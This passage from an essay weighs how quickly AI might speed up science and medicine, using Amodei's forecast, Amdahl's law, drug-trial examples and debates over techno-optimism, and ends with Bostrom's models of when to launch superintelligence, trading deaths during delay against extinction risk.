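Amodei bases his figure of 50 to 100 years on a guess about rare discoveries. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Because most such discoveries don't depend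 on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once, and he guesses that the rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold. He very much doubts that AI could produce a century's progress in a single year, since experiments would still take time and some would fail.

The history of CRISPR is good evidence that researchers overlook things. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's estimate that AI could speed up discovery tenfold, because he reasons from successes. To know how much skill explains those successes, one would also have to count the equally clever people who followed a hunch and found nothing.

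Amodei expects the compressed century to include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years, a figure also used in some models of when to build superintelligence. He admits that he used no rigorous method, and his estimate for cancer goes beyond the trend he cites. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year and concludes that people are on track to eliminate most of it this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. A fall of 95% would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

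Some readers found the forecast too timid. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the cleverest humans for five to ten years, although nothing obvious would stop it there. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote, where he wrote that powerful AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but that each further gain in intelligence will achieve less. The commenter agreed with Amodei about what the bottlenecks are, but did not see how anyone could be confident that most of them have no way round them.

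### A worked example

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with three spent on discovery and seven on trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the programme still takes 7.3 years, and even instant discovery would only shorten it to seven.

Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10, which gives about 1.4. The picture changes only when trials shorten too:

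| Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 7.7 times |

Amodei's forecast is close to the last row, since he thinks a drug could get from start to finish in about a year. He attributes part of the present delay to bureaucracy, but more of it to drugs that barely work. The average new cancer drug prolongs life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei points out that regulators cleared the mRNA Covid vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough.

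A stronger drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it may not make the trial shorter. The Covid trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that many people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's must continue until enough untreated people would have developed the disease. For ageing, a trial could take decades, and Amodei says the field badly needs reliable biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show early whether a drug is working. Researchers would then have to show that a change in the biomarker predicts a longer life, which also takes time, though stored blood samples from old studies might shorten the process.

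The length of trials matters even more if a cure takes several attempts, each building on the last, and Amodei allows for "a few tries". Three tries at 1.3 years each take about four years, well within his ten-year timetable, but three at 7.3 years each take about 22. The timetable therefore depends more on how quickly researchers can learn from patients than on how clever the AI is.

The example also understates the optimist's case because it follows a single drug. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and companies could find the money and patients to test them all, ten times as many drugs would eventually arrive each year, even if each still took 7.3 years. AI might also pick better candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. This could prove to be a larger contribution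 to medicine than faster development.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, where almost nothing stands between having an idea and testing it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In September, Quanta reported that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

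Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, wanted to see AI tested in a subject he knew well. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), he explains that he distrusted mathematics as a test because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it. He instead challenged AI companies to do a gigantic calculation of how particles scatter in a simplified theory of physics, to a level of precision that physicists call nine loops. Claude completed it about a month later.

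Although results like these don't cure anyone, they answer the objection that AI can only rearrange what people already know, and so support the part of Amodei's forecast that concerns the supply of intelligence. They also suggest why other fields lag. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits this kind of checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. The paper predicts that other disciplines will speed up to the extent that they can check their results in a similar way.

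Some scientists find that AI is poorly suited to the problems they work on. The physicist Matthew Schwartz, in *Claude-shaped science* (2026), writes that academics who try the models in their own work often see a gap between the trend lines in AI progress and the results they get. He instead let Claude look for problems that suited it. He built a toolkit for exact calculations, BootLoops, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often correct but of little scientific interest. They improved when specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

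### Medicine and the laboratory

The best test case in medicine so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, identifying the drug candidate took 18 months, and the first small tests in people were complete 30 months after the search began. In the next trial, 17 patients took a placebo and three groups of 18 took different doses of rentosertib. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that after 12 weeks the group on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air, on average, than before. That is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity, but results from 18 people over 12 weeks cannot show that the drug prolongs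 life.

On 9 September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Insilico began its search for a target in about 2019, so the programme would take roughly a decade. AI shortened the first stage, but the later stages are taking about as long as usual.

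The first stage keeps getting shorter. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes asking Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many modern drugs must. This used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target. Claude succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked. In the worked example, this reduces the 0.3 and leaves the seven unchanged.

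*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States with records of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If a scientist can now do 40 hours of work in 33, she can get about a fifth more done each week. This is a large gain for such a new technology, but far less than a tenfold increase.

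In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a summary of the survey, Hall reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, such as physical experiments and data collection. Some 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Hall cautions that the survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, so the average scientist may save less time.

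A laboratory that can test only ten hypotheses can choose better ones if it has a hundred to pick from, so a growing backlog is not necessarily a bad sign. The benefit depends on how well anyone can rank the hypotheses before testing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

There is also some evidence that AI changes which questions scientists ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that scientists who use AI have more influence individually, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed also reported a shift towards safer questions. This poses a difficulty for Amodei, who says that the most important discoveries often began as afterthoughts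 that looked unpromising. If AI mostly helps people do more of what already looks promising, the number of papers could rise much faster than the number of discoveries as important as CRISPR.

Forecasts of larger gains mostly describe what AI could do if people used it fully. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and set out several scenarios. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the main figures in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If researchers made full use of present AI, it could take over 27% to 52% of the hours they put into a new study, with a median of 38%. Output in statistics and in computer science would roughly double. Amdahl's law gives similar numbers. If AI does half the hours and nothing else causes delay, a researcher can finish twice as many studies, and if it does 38%, 1.6 times as many. In the scenario where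 AI does everything, output would grow by a factor of 16.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the survey asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so it measured expectations, not results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Liao and colleagues also studied how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. These tasks take up a lot of a scientist's week, but they are seldom what delays a new drug.

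### Does adoption set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even a much cleverer AI would change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide this change into three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the last to take decades.

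"AI as Normal Technology" gives electricity as a precedent for slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Where mistakes can kill people, adoption is slower still, for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

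Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to new knowledge. Learning whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, and they think societies will not and should not let AI developers freely increase the number of such experiments. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that people needn't worry so much about how fast AI's capabilities grow, because both benefits and harms come only when the technology is used. Many optimists would welcome the conclusion that there is little need to slow AI down, but it also weakens their case for haste. If hospitals and regulators limit how fast new cures arrive, developing an AI two years sooner may bring a cure hardly any sooner.

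One reply is that a slow start proves little about what follows. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The comparison with electricity has a weak point, because a capable AI could do some of the work of its own adoption, while an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI can already use an office's existing software, so the office may need less rebuilding than a factory did.

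Amodei argues instead that medicine is an exception. Companies take far too long to develop drugs, he says, but once a good drug exists, doctors generally use it. That is fair for rich countries but much less so for poor ones, as the history of smallpox vaccination shows.

The most important reply is that AI may speed up the slow stages themselves. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common specification that lets AI agents run microscopes, robotic arms and other laboratory instruments. Anthropic says the specification cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and that the agents can run experiments round the clock. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could search medical records for patients suited to clinical trials, where recruitment is a common cause of delay.

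These tools save the time people spend setting up experiments, but they do not make cells divide faster. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist whose own automated laboratories are entirely virtual, told Hall that physical automation so far works mostly for some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Physical automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. On the evidence of 2026, AI has made the slow stages of research somewhat easier, but nobody has yet shown that it can shorten a large trial from years to months. Such a result would be the best single sign that Amodei is right about the timetable.

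### What is within reach, and when

The problems within AI's reach today are those that a computer can check, such as proofs, algorithms and long calculations. Much research on AI itself, including some safety research, belongs in this group because the experiments run on computers.

Medicine comes later, and how much later depends largely on clinical trials. A drug programme that began in January 2027 would finish in spring 2028 at the pace Amodei imagines, but in spring 2034 with fast discovery and ordinary trials. Rentosertib might reach patients around 2030 if its trial succeeds. More AI-designed drugs could plausibly follow in the 2030s, especially for infections and other illnesses where doctors can tell within weeks or months whether a treatment works. Preventing Alzheimer's and treating ageing itself could easily take until the 2040s or beyond unless somebody finds reliable biomarkers.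 These dates are rough, and they would be much earlier if trials took one year instead of seven.

In energy, AI could help find better batteries, as Hassabis hopes, but companies would still have to build the factories to make them. AI research would help least with hunger and other problems that people already know how to solve.

Which fields AI speeds up most matters to anyone who wants to hurry its development. If AI speeds up computer science more than clinical trials, more powerful AI is likely to arrive well before most of the cures, and people will have to manage its risks while still waiting for many of its benefits.

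## What past progress does and does not show

Optimists who accept that powerful AI may arrive before most of its benefits can still point out that people have lived with dangerous technologies for centuries while life has improved enormously. Steven Pinker makes the best-known version of this case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that the world has improved over the past 250 to 300 years on every measure in a long list, including life expectancy, child deaths, poverty, equal rights and pollution. Danaher notes that Pinker sees reason, science and humanism as the deepest causes of this progress, and better crops and medicines as the more immediate ones.

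### Health and poverty since 1800

Three of these trends carry most of the argument:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | More than 2 in 5 (1800), nearly 1 in 4 (1950), 1 in 11 (1990) | 1 in 27 (2024) |
| World life expectancy | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) |
| People in extreme poverty | About 60% (1950) | About 10% (2026) |

The figures for children come from Parrou and Kraus (2026), *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* shows that people now live longer at every age, so the gain in lifespan does not come only from saving children. Mahler (2026), *Extreme Poverty*, counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. His estimates for the early decades are uncertain because few countries ran surveys then, but no plausible error could account for a fall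 in the extreme poverty rate from 60% to 10%. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026.

Progress has recently slowed. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, less than half the number in 2000. But WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that the pace of decline has dropped by more than 60% since 2015. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025), which uses different estimates, projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation. By 2023, life expectancy had almost returned to its pre-pandemic level, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026), but healthy life expectancy was recovering more slowly. Mahler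 calculates that if countries stay on their present paths, extreme poverty will rise to about 15% of the world's population by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people.

A shortage of inventions does not explain the slowdown. Mahler traces much of the lack of progress against poverty to conflict, poor economic management and corruption, and WHO says that proven, cheap methods could prevent most child deaths. A boy born in Chad is 39 times as likely to die before age five as a boy born in Norway, even though the same vaccines exist for both. As with smallpox, institutions had to bring the technology to people, so it is hard to say how much of the long improvement is due to technology alone.

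### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon argued that such progress should continue because growth depends on ideas, which are in principle unlimited, rather than on any particular material. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less of it or invent a substitute.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to run short of resources. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that any raw material Ehrlich chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each at that September's prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would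 pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost about 58% of their real value.

Simon was partly lucky with his dates, because commodity prices were high in 1980. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won roughly three fifths of them. Simon could still be right about the long run, because a price can rise in most decades and end the century lower if its few falls are steep enough. But the result of the original bet is poor evidence for either man's theory.

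In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet. They listed fifteen measures, such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest, and predicted that all of them would get worse. Simon declined, saying that he would bet on human welfare but not on the state of the environment. His refusal points to a limit of his theory, which works best for goods that people buy and sell. A shortage of copper raises its price, which gives millions of people a reason to do something about the shortage. Damage to the climate has no price unless a government puts one on it, and no market puts a price on the chance of human extinction.

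### The inference from past to future

The trends and the bet are both about the past. To reach a conclusion about AI, the optimist needs something like this:

1. Technology has so far brought more good than harm.
2. Future technology will resemble past technology in whatever respects produced that result.
3. Therefore technology will probably go on bringing more good than harm.

Most people who know the figures accept premise 1, at least for human beings. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, points out that the premise looks less secure if animals count. Factory farming is less than a century old, and he estimates that the number of animals it now kills each year is about equal to the number of humans who have ever lived.

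Premise 2 is harder to judge because it requires some idea of what those respects are. Two of the worst mistakes of the last century, both involving the engineer Thomas Midgley, help to identify them. In 1921 Midgley, who worked for General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year, and some doctors warned that the fumes would slowly harm everyone else. Sales spread around the world anyway. Rich countries began to phase out the fuel in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans then living by an average of 2.6 points.

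Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses them to show how a cure for one danger can create another. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safe to breathe. For decades, nobody understood that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists first warned of the danger in 1974, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase CFCs out. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer, had spent more than a decade looking for substitutes and expected to profit from them. United Nations scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

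Nielsen concludes from cases like these that markets make products safer when they harm customers quickly and visibly, but often do little when the harm is slow or spread thinly over everyone, so governments have to step in. After crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, sales collapsed and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Governments stepped in to deal with lead and CFCs, so an optimist can fairly cite both as evidence that people correct their mistakes.

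But in both cases people had decades to notice the harm and act. They also needed luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, pointed out that industry might have based its chemicals on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so that choice could have opened a hole over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. Premise 2 therefore holds only for technologies whose harms are gradual or limited enough for people to recover from them.

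Nuclear weapons fit the pattern less well. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, talked him out of it. Four Soviet submarines were in the area, and Arkhipov happened to be on that one. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If he had guessed otherwise, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so he was not the only safeguard, but neither incident shows a reliable way of correcting mistakes.

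### Why survival is weak evidence

The absence of nuclear war so far, which an optimist may cite, is compatible with a high level of risk. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since then, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be 0.99^77, or about 46%. Yet a risk of 1% a year makes war more likely than not within a lifetime. Even with an annual risk of 3.8%, there would have been about a 5% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 77 years.

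Catastrophes that would kill everyone raise a further difficulty because they leave nobody to record them. Imagine 1,000 planets where a new technology has a 1% chance of wiping out the inhabitants, and another 1,000 where the chance is 50%. The inhabitants would survive on about 990 planets in the first group and about 500 in the second. All the survivors would have a history without such a catastrophe, and some may conclude that the pessimists have always been wrong, even on planets where the risk was 50%.

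Philosophers disagree about what these people should conclude. Some think they should consider themselves about twice as likely to live on the safer kind of planet, because it has about twice as many survivors. That still leaves about one chance in three that they live on the dangerous kind. Others think they learn nothing from their survival, since they could not have observed the alternative. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this effect the "anthropic shadow", and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

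The effect does not weaken the evidence about ordinary harms. If medicines had killed more people than they saved, plenty of people would be alive to report it, so the fall in child deaths is good evidence that medicine will go on helping children. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, which is one reason to take near-misses seriously as evidence. The record is nearly uninformative only about total catastrophe, the outcome that the most worried critics of AI have in mind.

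### Can anyone foresee inventions?

Danaher considers a more general attack on arguments about the future, which he calls the irrationality critique. According to this critique, people can settle disputes about the present by collecting better data, but they can't do this for inventions nobody has made yet. Michael Keary, for example, complains that models of climate policy often assume that clean technology will improve smoothly. In the past, bursts of invention have alternated with long quiet periods, and some breakthroughs were pure luck. The philosopher Alexander Wilson goes further and compares techno-optimism to superstition. He says that because optimists have no reliable probabilities, they behave as if the future would reward them for believing in it.

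In *How to Think About Progress* (2024), Nicholas Agar, Stuart Whatley and Dan Weijers describe a related mistake called "horizon bias", the tendency to assume that an invention must be close because experts can describe it convincingly. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, in time for the US bicentennial. They knew roughly what a cure would involve but didn't realize how many separate diseases they were dealing with. Amodei's compressed century is likewise plausible in outline but has no reliable date.

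Experts can also be too sceptical. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would "never go off". Few mathematicians expected AI to settle famous problems as soon as it did. Horizon bias is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it does not show that the technology is far away.

Danaher thinks the irrationality critique is in a sense unanswerable, since nobody can see more than a few years ahead. He suggests two ways to cope with it. In one, people who think life is already good aim to keep it that way, which doesn't require predicting the future. This is a sensible form of optimism, but it doesn't help someone who wants superintelligence because she thinks the present is bad.

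His other reply is that the critique applies equally to pessimists. If nobody can assign reliable probabilities to future inventions, nobody is entitled to be confident of disaster either. He is right, and this counts against the more certain predictions of doom. But it does not follow that people should treat the two errors as equally serious. Researchers who rely on a new technology to cure cancer can try something else if it fails, but nobody could do so after a technology had destroyed humanity. A person who admits to knowing very little about the odds therefore has a reason to care about which mistakes she could undo.

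### What agency-based optimism supports

Danaher's own position avoids prediction as far as possible. He develops it from the work of the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who argues that hopeful beliefs are useful when they lead people to act. It makes four claims:

1. It is rational to believe that technology could at least possibly, and perhaps probably, play a key role in making the good prevail.
2. Whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together, including the goals they choose and the institutions they build.
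3. If people believe that they can succeed, they become more likely to succeed, because they are more likely to do what success requires.
4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

The third claim is the most open to doubt. Danaher supports it with psychological research on individuals. Shelley Taylor and her colleagues, for instance, studied people with HIV or breast cancer and found that those who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves. Such findings are weak evidence about humanity as a whole. A hopeful patient can take her own medicine, but building an international institution requires many people, and a hopeful citizen may be so confident that others will do it that she does nothing. Bortolotti warns against this complacency, and Danaher agrees that the belief is worthless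 without effort.

Like Danaher's general argument for techno-optimism, these claims leave open how fast to go. Someone who campaigns for a pause in AI development could say she has more faith in collective action than people who think a pause is impossible. The second claim may even favour going slower where institutions take longer to build than machines. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the agreement to phase them out, which was quick for international diplomacy. But effort sometimes means hurrying, because people gain nothing by holding back a remedy they already have and know is safe.

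### Ngo's revision

Ngo takes that last point seriously. He complains that the first malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because the WHO wanted further precautions after other regulators had approved it. He thinks techno-optimism was the right philosophy for almost all of human history and that people still underrate what technology and free markets can do for them, but he no longer considers himself a techno-optimist.

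He sees three weaknesses that grew during the twentieth century. Wars became more destructive, technology made it possible to exploit people and animals on a far larger scale, and small groups gained the power to do great damage, for example by engineering viruses. These alone would not have changed his mind. He says that wars have also become rarer and that cheap artificial meat may one day end factory farming.

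AI changed Ngo's view of technological progress because AI systems could be the ones making decisions. He thinks technology has generally served human values because humans chose how to use it, and each person who used it to improve their own life improved the world a little. AI systems that act for themselves would push the world towards their own values in the same way. He thinks those values will most likely be good, but he does not think anyone understands how AI systems acquire their motives well enough to rely on that. He therefore recommends techno-humanism, a term he borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which would put as much scientific effort into understanding minds, values and institutions as into building more powerful machines.

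Some readers replied that many techno-optimists already hold humanist values and need no new name for them. Like Elmore, Ngo bears the burden of proof for treating AI as an exception, but he objects specifically that people controlled how they used past technology. Premise 2 takes that control for granted, and AI could remove it. The historical argument keeps much of its strength if AI remains a tool, but otherwise we cannot predict what will happen from the fall in child mortality.

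Ngo adds that humanity gains little from speed, because on a cosmic scale it has plenty of time, and it could not start again after losing control. That may well be true of the species, but speed matters to someone already old or ill who will die if a treatment arrives twenty years late.

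## The cost of delay to people alive today

Andreessen speaks bluntly for such people in his manifesto, where he calls it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that could have saved lives. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued more carefully in *The Costs of Caution* (2023), an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that if people built machines able to do everything human researchers do, and the machines worked as intended, cures that might otherwise take until 2200 could arrive within years. On this argument, people would die because of delay, and those who favour caution ought to admit it even if they think caution is still justified.

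The deaths that occur during a delay are real, though "murder" is the wrong word for a policy whose supporters are trying to keep everyone alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If a year's delay postpones by one year an AI that would prevent all of them, 62 million lives are lost. If safety researchers use that year to cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, the delay saves an average of 82 million lives, which is one per cent of 8.2 billion, and so saves more than it loses. If they cut the chance by only half a point, it saves 41 million and is a mistake. The break-even point is a cut of about three quarters of a percentage point per year of delay.

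This sum includes only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might come to exist, so on that view extinction is worse than eight billion early deaths because it also prevents all later generations. Bostrom is known for impersonal arguments, and in 2003 he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In the 2026 paper he adopts the person-affecting view and asks what would be best for people now alive, most of whom will otherwise be dead within several decades. He leaves the impersonal view for future work.

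### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He rejects some critics' comparison of building it to playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play goes home healthy, whereas humanity is already ill. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may live for several months without bypass surgery. The operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years.

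In his simplest model, the average person lives another 40 years if superintelligence is never developed. He gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

He compares the two lives using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year of death, or of catastrophe, for those who have survived so far. If it stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard rate of 2.5% a year. The 20-year-old's rate is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. This is finite because accidents and other misfortunes would still kill people eventually.

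If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan would give a 30-year-old another 120 years, and a limit of 67%.

The result follows easily from the assumptions, so most of the argument is about whether the assumptions are true. The figure of 1,400 years is for a world without ageing. Bostrom considers it conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents or copy minds into computers. A reader who finds these ideas far-fetched may reasonably put more weight on the 33% figure.

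### A simple rule for when to launch

A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Delaying AI similarly gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people die in the meantime. The following rule illustrates this trade-off but leaves out much that Bostrom includes.

Let *m* be the hazard rate from ordinary causes, *p* the risk of launching today, and *g* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. After *t* years a person is still alive with probability e^(−*mt*), and the launch would then kill her with probability *p*e^(−*gt*). Her chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

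e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*gt*)).

Write *r* for the launch risk at a given moment. If she waits slightly longer, she gains safety at the rate *gr*. She also loses something at the rate *m*(1 − *r*), because she may die before a launch that would have gone well. She should wait as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

*r* = *m* / (*m* + *g*),

so she does best to launch when the risk has fallen to that level. Starting from a risk of 50%, the rule gives these waits:

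| Hazard while waiting (*m*) | Safety progress (*g*) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 1% a year | 71% | None |
| 2.5% a year | 10% a year | 20% | About 9 years |
| 2.5% a year | 50% a year | 5% | About 5 years |
| 0.1% a year | 10% a year | 1% | About 39 years |

An early launch makes most sense when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate.

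The hazard in the last row is a guess at the yearly chance that something other than AI makes humanity extinct. This is the relevant hazard for someone who cares only whether the species survives. She would wait 39 years, while someone concerned with her own survival would wait nine, even though they agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes, without using the formula, that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks.

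The hazard of 2.5% also overstates how many people will die soon. Sixty-two million deaths among 8.2 billion people is a rate of less than 0.8% a year. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but only by assuming that many people die young, when most die old. At the present death rate, the rule gives a wait of nearly 20 years instead of nine. The best wait for everyone now alive is somewhere between the two, because their death rate will rise as they age. Bostrom's main models use the same constant hazard, so they probably overstate the benefit of haste.

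### What moves the best date

Bostrom maximises expected years of life, which gives almost the same answers as the simple rule when life after a successful launch is very long. He measures safety progress by how much of the risk disappears each year, so "50%" means that the risk halves annually. That is faster than a continuous rate of 50%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is 3.9 years instead of about five. He then adds other considerations one by one:

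| What counts | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
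| The same, with diminishing returns to longer life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

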